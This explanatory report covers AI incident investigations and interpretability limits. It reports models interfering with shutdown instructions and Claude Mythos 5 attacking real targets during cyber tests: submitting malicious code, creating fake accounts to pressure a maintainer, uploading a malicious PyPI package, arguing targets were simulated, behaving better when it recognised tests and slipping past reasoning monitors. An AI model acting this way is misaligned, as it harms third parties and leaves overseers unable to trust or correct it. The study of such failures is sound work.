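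The investigators needed no features or circuits for this. Rewording a prompt takes little effort and changes one thing at a time, and the result gave the developer a practical step, writing clearer instructions. But it did not establish whether the explanation held in other cases. Palisade later reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered even when the instructions explicitly told them not to. Ambiguity was a cause in the case the DeepMind researchers studied, but removing it did not reliably prevent interference in new ones. Knowing what the model computes when the two instructions conflict might have helped predict which wordings would fail.

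### The attack on a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered a more serious anomaly in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model tries to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, as was usual in AISI's cyber tests at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm.

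In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. This suggests an innocent explanation, that the model mistook real people for simulated ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident without an internet connection.

On a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They either let the model continue from each edited summary or asked it about the maintainer.

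With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. When the researchers let it carry on instead, it continued the attack, and it still did so in all 25 replays that included all 16 statements. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in three of 25 replays.

A simple mistake about the maintainer cannot explain this, because correcting the mistake changed the model's answers but not its actions. Five of the other six models in the comparison also often attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would cause harm. The size of the gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap.

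Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12 percent of its answers, it treated a date in 2026 as a sign of simulation, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. All the bad arguments favored continuing, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded it, because a model that convinces itself to continue past an obstacle completes more tasks, but they acknowledge that their evidence for a cause in training is indirect.

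These conclusions all come from replays, the model's answers to questions, and its written reasoning, rather than from its activations. The researchers note that the answers and written reasoning are self-reports, which are hard to verify.

### Looking inside Mythos 5

Anthropic did examine activations when it investigated a similar attack by the same model. The attack happened during an exercise built by an outside company. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the system and the model was online. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed the package.

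In July 2026, Anthropic said Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

Much of the evidence against the first explanation came from questioning copies of the model and replaying the incident. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its reasoning for about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. Mentions that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model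 still went ahead in about 45 percent of replays, about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

In another set of replays, the researchers measured how quickly a reminder lost its effect. They told the model to leave alone any system not named in its task, and varied the number of turns between that reminder and the next harmful step.

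| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This measured relationship between a condition and the rate of a failure is a small part of what a failure physics needs, and the researchers found it from the model's behavior alone. They suspect that the model's recent activity gives it a momentum that overrides the instruction. A natural next step would be to try to measure that momentum inside the model.

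Anthropic gathered the internal evidence with two tools that read activations without tracing a circuit. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the middle step is ordinary prose. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training improves both models together, and Anthropic reports that the descriptions become more informative as the reconstruction improves. The other tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word, such as "perhaps".

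Both tools gave hints that the model's certainty was less complete than it looked:

- **Words of doubt.** Where Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated, the template lens picked up words such as "probably" at 11.6 percent of positions, compared with 8.2 percent in matched text.
- **Signs of reality.** The model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19 percent), the autoencoder's descriptions contained some indication that it was real, although the surrounding text did not.
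- **Rationalization.** The model gave 2,430 answers in which it called its actions harmless and its surroundings simulated. For 103 of them (4 percent), the descriptions repeatedly mentioned things like building a justification for continuing.

These signals are weak. The 19 percent figure would be more informative alongside the rate at which the tool gives the same indication when a model really is in a simulation. Anthropic offers an innocent explanation for the third result, which is that a model arguing that its situation is simulated is literally writing a justification for continuing. Autoencoder descriptions can also be false. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state.

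A comparison in another incident has a similar weakness. An unreleased Anthropic model gave 300 answers when asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 225 answers it indicated that it would not attack real targets, but in 210 of those it continued the task, usually arguing that the targets were simulated. The autoencoder gave a stable sign of rationalization in ten of the 210, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If that second group was the remaining 15 answers, the same rate would produce fewer than one sign on average, so finding none is weak evidence that the two groups differ.

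Anthropic's researchers write that they trust written reasoning and answers to questions most, because they have the most experience interpreting them, and trust replays and internal tools less. This ranking is awkward here because the written reasoning misled them in July, but it fairly reflects how immature the internal tools are.

The table sorts the main conclusions about Mythos 5 from the two investigations by the evidence behind them.

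| Conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Strong signs that a target was real often failed to stop the attack | Replays |
| The model's answers about harm did not match its actions | Direct questions, compared with replays |
| It read the evidence with a bias toward continuing | Written reasoning and direct questions |
| It may have had doubts that it did not write down | Activations, which Anthropic considers weak evidence |
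| Training favored this kind of reasoning | A hypothesis; Anthropic found no single root cause |

Internal evidence thus played little part. Without it, the investigators would have reached nearly the same account of what the model did and when it stopped, but they would have lost a clue about whether the model was mistaken or was, in some sense, ignoring what it had registered. Developers have good reason to want that clue. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the PyPI attack because the reasoning led them to treat the target as simulated. A monitor that read activations might be less prone to this error, though a signal in 4 percent of answers is far too weak a basis for one.

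### Internal features in system cards

Anthropic also examines the internals of its models before release and describes some of the results in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, it trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, lists features labeled "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers used slopes, as in the tracing procedure described earlier, to estimate which features mattered to a particular action.

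When a model does something reckless in testing, such features can suggest whether it had registered that the action was wrong. The system card for Mythos 5 reports internal evidence that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive (Anthropic uses "reckless" for pressing on with a task despite possible harm). This was a correct and rather important hint about the model, which attacked a stranger's software project a few weeks later. But it came with no estimate of how often the model would act recklessly, in what circumstances, or how far it would go. Anthropic released the model, and its September assessment concedes that its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment this severe.

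System cards also use internal features to study whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests. The share was higher in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes an experiment in which researchers find the activations that accompany unspoken recognition of a test, suppress them, and see whether the model behaves differently.

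The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) reports that suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested made it misbehave more in some scenarios, though generally no more than earlier Claude models did. Some of its good behavior in tests therefore depended on recognizing that it was being tested. Outside observation could hardly have shown this, because a developer can't remove that recognition by instructing the model. Steering a model's activations in this way may also disturb other things, so such experiments need a comparison with steering in random directions.

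### Decisions and repairs

No release depended on the planted faults, and the shutdown study led to a change of wording. The 2026 incidents had larger consequences. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and redesigned the tests before resuming most of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and its September assessment describe tighter security, wider monitoring, and work to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehavior. Anthropic also added tests before release, including a capture-the-flag task that can't be solved within the permitted scope.

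All of these are sensible responses to what the models did, and none of them needed the evidence from activations. Anthropic also searched its training data and past models for the cause of the biased reasoning but found no definitive one. It did find that adding more training environments aimed at good behavior reduced the bias on a held-out test. On the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's scale, this is an unknown cause with a correction that seems to help.

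Researchers have checked newer models on fresh cases, and the results vary greatly with the test. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated cyber exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic built its own simulation of the PyPI incident and counted severely harmful actions.

| Model | AISI's 100 exercises | Anthropic's simulation |
|---|---|---|
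| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | About 30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | About 30% |

The problem has almost disappeared by AISI's figures, but has shrunk by less than two-thirds by Anthropic's. Mythos 5's reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 percent of AISI's exercises, while the newer Claude models' reasoning did so far more often. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at noticing tests, and Anthropic's figures have the same flaw. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

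Anthropic could help settle this by steering Mythos 5.1 away from recognizing the test and rerunning the 100 exercises, then comparing the results with those from steering it in random directions. If attacks stayed near 0.3 percent, the case for a real repair would be much stronger. If they rose toward 60 percent while the random directions had no effect, much of the improvement would have come from the model recognizing the test.

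## How a mistaken or incomplete explanation of a model can mislead

The experiment proposed for Mythos 5.1 includes random directions because an interpretability method can produce a convincing result when there is nothing to find. An explanation based on such a result has no more support than the bladder effect had at Macondo. An explanation can also mislead by describing something real but leaving out part of the cause, as the O-ring erosion model did, and this kind of error is harder to catch.

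### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found regions of the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

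*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI researchers are making similar mistakes. In its main example, researchers gave the language model BERT random weights, which contained nothing learned about language. A probe trained on the model's activations could still distinguish positive from negative film reviews better than chance. This is probably because random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them. "Dreadful" and "delightful" still produce different activations, and the probe can learn the difference.

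A fairer test of a probe compares the real model with random ones instead of with guessing:

1. Train a probe on one layer of the real model and record its accuracy.
2. Give the model new random weights 100 times, and train the same kind of probe on each version.
3. Count the random versions, r, on which the probe does at least as well as on the real model, and calculate

p = (1 + r) / (100 + 1)

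If none of the 100 random versions does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, which is good evidence that the probe detects something training produced. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

On 1,000 film reviews, sentiment probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer passed this test. BERT may still represent sentiment, but the probes' accuracy was not evidence that it does. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did pass, but only on the middle layers. Probes for the location of cities and other places also passed on the last layers of a small trained model, where they did better than on random versions of those layers.

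Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described what activated each feature, then used the description to pick out the words on which the feature was active. In the larger models, descriptions of features from the random copies often scored about as well as those from the trained models.

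The features in trained models became more abstract in later layers, whereas those in random copies mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score for readable labels cannot show that the features come from anything the model learned. Because the features differed, they do not conclude that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed part of the autoencoder at or near random values and left the language model unchanged. The altered autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.73 for making targeted edits to the model, compared with 0.72 for normal ones.

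They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check how many an autoencoder would recover. In the more realistic of two versions, each of the four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. An investigator could therefore have an autoencoder that reconstructs activations well but lacks the feature behind a rare anomaly.

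### Many circuits for one behavior

Comparing a result with random networks does not help when a trained network supports several conflicting explanations. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable because the evidence cannot single out one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how severe this problem can be in a network small enough to search almost completely.

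The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1 and otherwise gives 0. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler logical steps:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas give the right output for all four possible inputs, but they use different intermediate steps. It seems reasonable to ask which steps the network uses.

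Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then worked out which logical steps each neuron in a circuit could stand for. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.6 when one of them is 1, and 1.4 when both are. The neuron computes "A or B" if a researcher counts activations above 0.3 as "on", but "A and B" if the threshold is 1. Choices like this gave the 85 circuits an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

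They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. To check a match, they copied activations from a run on one input into a run on another and compared the result with what the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, probably because the network had less spare capacity. Selecting for the simplest explanation still left more than one.

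These networks are tiny, and nobody can list every circuit in a language model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that reads handwritten digits. A language model might have fewer valid circuits to choose from because it does many things at once, but researchers would have to show this.

Researchers can have even more explanations to choose from if they are flexible about how an algorithm's steps correspond to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match any algorithm to any network that performs the task. They also matched an algorithm for the name task to Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task, and the copied activations still had the predicted effect 100 percent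 of the time.

When researchers allowed only linear mappings between an explanation and a model, they came close to a perfect match only if the model was fully trained. Huang and colleagues used the same restriction to predict whether Llama's answers were right, then tested their method on unfamiliar prompts. Both choices make a meaningless match less likely.

Having several explanations is not always a problem. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions. A developer could use either of two circuits if both predicted the same failures and the same effects of a repair. But circuits whose predictions match on every input tested so far may differ on the next input, and a repair based on the wrong circuit may not work.

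### When another part takes over

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains a small example in which two explanations are each half of the truth. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal parts, A and B. Its output is 1 if either part is 1:

A = X,  B = X,  output = A or B

A circuit containing only A reproduces the network perfectly, and so does one containing only B. As with the two routes to "goblin", ablating either part alone doesn't change the output. But when X is 0, setting either A or B to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that both parts matter.

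Real models have backups of this kind. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues ablated the three main name-mover heads in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5 percent, because other heads compensated for the loss.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) traces part of this compensation to two later heads that normally lower the score of a name that earlier heads have promoted. Suppose the name-movers add 3 to the right name's score and the suppressing heads take away 2, leaving 1. If researchers ablate the name-movers, the suppressing heads have little left to suppress, so the score falls only from 1 to about 0, even though the name-movers had added 3. In GPT-2 small, these two heads accounted for 39 percent of the compensation, and much of the rest came from backup heads that work differently.

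Larger models also compensate for ablated layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind as it completed factual statements. They measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the model's answer, then how far the score fell when they ablated that layer. They expected the fall to be at least as large as the contribution, since ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more.

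The compensation was only partial on average. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports it in models of several families and sizes, with large differences between prompts and occasional overcorrection, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

Something similar happens without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighboring layers add to a model's running list of activations, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two additions point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In five of seven model families, the typical value for neighboring layers was between −0.15 and −0.3, so each layer typically reversed part of what the previous layer had added.

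When the researchers made a layer's addition stronger, the next layer's correction grew roughly in proportion. The next layer canceled the addition almost completely along some directions and reinforced it along a smaller number. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is one reason researchers often have to steer so strongly to get an effect. The correction also means that a monitor reading a single layer could flag something that the next layer removes.

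The practical danger for a developer is a repair that works only on the prompts used to test it. Ablating one route to a bad output may prevent that output on those prompts, while a second route still produces it on others. The developer's account of the first route would be correct, as Thiokol's account of the gas jets was, but it would not reveal the second.

### Why people believe a poor explanation

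Bad explanations do harm only if people rely on them. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two popular tools that chart how much each input affects a model's predictions. They observed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Their technical training was not enough to prevent these mistakes.

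In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with an added remark about the brain that was irrelevant to the argument. On a scale from −3 to 3, the remark raised nonexperts' average rating of the bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16. It barely changed their rating of the good ones. Students taking a neuroscience course were also swayed, but experts were not.

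The effect extends beyond neuroscience. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016), in *The Seductive Allure Is a Reductive Allure*, found that people generally prefer explanations that mention a more basic science, even when the mention is irrelevant. An account of a chatbot's behavior in terms of its neurons might have the same appeal.

Accurate information about a model can also hinder the people using it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) had people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to look at.

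None of these experiments involved circuits or features, and no published study seems to have tested whether explanations based on them make AI developers overconfident. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, but there is no documented case of a company releasing a model because of a reassuring mechanistic explanation. Test results and users' reactions falsely reassured OpenAI about GPT-4o, and Mythos 5's own statements falsely reassured Anthropic about that model. The comparison with Macondo and Challenger is therefore a warning about what could happen as companies rely more on evidence from models' internals.

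### The case for using partial evidence

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects interpretability to become a diagnostic tool, which he compares to an MRI scan in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers would check a model for problems such as a tendency to deceive or seek power, try to correct what they found, and check it again. He wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

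Developers could use interpretability to investigate anomalies without explaining a whole model, just as doctors can act on a scan without a complete theory of the body. But they would need to know how often their interpretability tools miss a problem, and nobody has established that rate for a frontier model.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither interpretability nor behavioral tests will give developers high confidence that an advanced model is not deceiving them. Current methods leave much of a model unexplained, so a search that finds no deception may have missed it. Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several safeguards.

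A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose tests of behavior miss 20 percent of dangerous models and an internal monitor misses 50 percent. If the two kinds of miss are unrelated, a dangerous model gets past both with probability

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

Even this poor monitor halves the number of dangerous models that get through, but it adds nothing if both methods miss the same models. The benefit can also disappear if the developer tests less because the monitor's readings are clean. If the tests then miss 40 percent of dangerous models and the monitor misses half of those, 20 percent get through, the same share as without the monitor.

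It therefore makes sense to treat worrying and reassuring readings of a model's internals differently. A worrying reading can justify an investigation even if it often proves to be a false alarm, but a reassuring one should not replace any other test when the monitor's miss rate is unknown. Ignoring weak evidence can also mean missing a warning. For instance, following up the internal hint in Mythos 5's system card might have given more warning of the attacks.

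### Checks for a working explanation

Developers can often find out whether an explanation works before they have to rely on it. In the invented goblin case, investigators might believe that one neuron, active when the tone is mischievous, makes the model mention goblins.

1. They should write down a numerical prediction before running the experiment. They might predict that ablating the neuron will cut goblin mentions from 40 per 10,000 responses to fewer than 5. If mentions fall only to 20, the investigators have probably missed another route. Without the written figure, they could easily have counted a drop by half as a success.
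2. They should test a rival explanation on a case where it predicts something different. Perhaps the neuron responds to words like "sneaky" and "little" whatever the tone. A mischievous prompt without those words, and a serious one with them, would separate the two. The investigators should also ablate other neurons of similar strength, in case almost any damage makes goblins rarer.
3. They should run the same procedure on an untrained network. If it finds an equally convincing "goblin neuron" there, the original finding means little. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this need not be expensive. Twenty random versions are enough to get p below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048, and some simpler controls, such as shuffling the labels on the data, need no new model.
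4. They should reproduce fresh failures. These are goblin responses that played no part in developing the explanation, preferably from other users and later dates. The proposed circuit should mention goblins in the same places as the model, which is what error agreement measures, and removing the cause should prevent the mentions.
5. They should state the range over which they tested the explanation, including the version of the model, the languages, the prompt formats and the length of the conversations. Joshi and colleagues complain that interpretability findings often fail to generalize and that researchers describe causes in stronger terms than their evidence allows. The range should include the number of tests. If 300 Spanish prompts produce no goblins after the repair, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, because 95 percent confidence allows a rate of up to roughly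 3/300.

The first and fourth checks would have shown that the circuits for the name task were incomplete, and the third would have revealed the problem with the sentiment probes. An explanation that passes all five checks could still fail on inputs outside its stated range, so developers should have to extend the testing to such inputs before they use the explanation on them, much as an airline needs the FAA's approval to fly an airplane past its limit.
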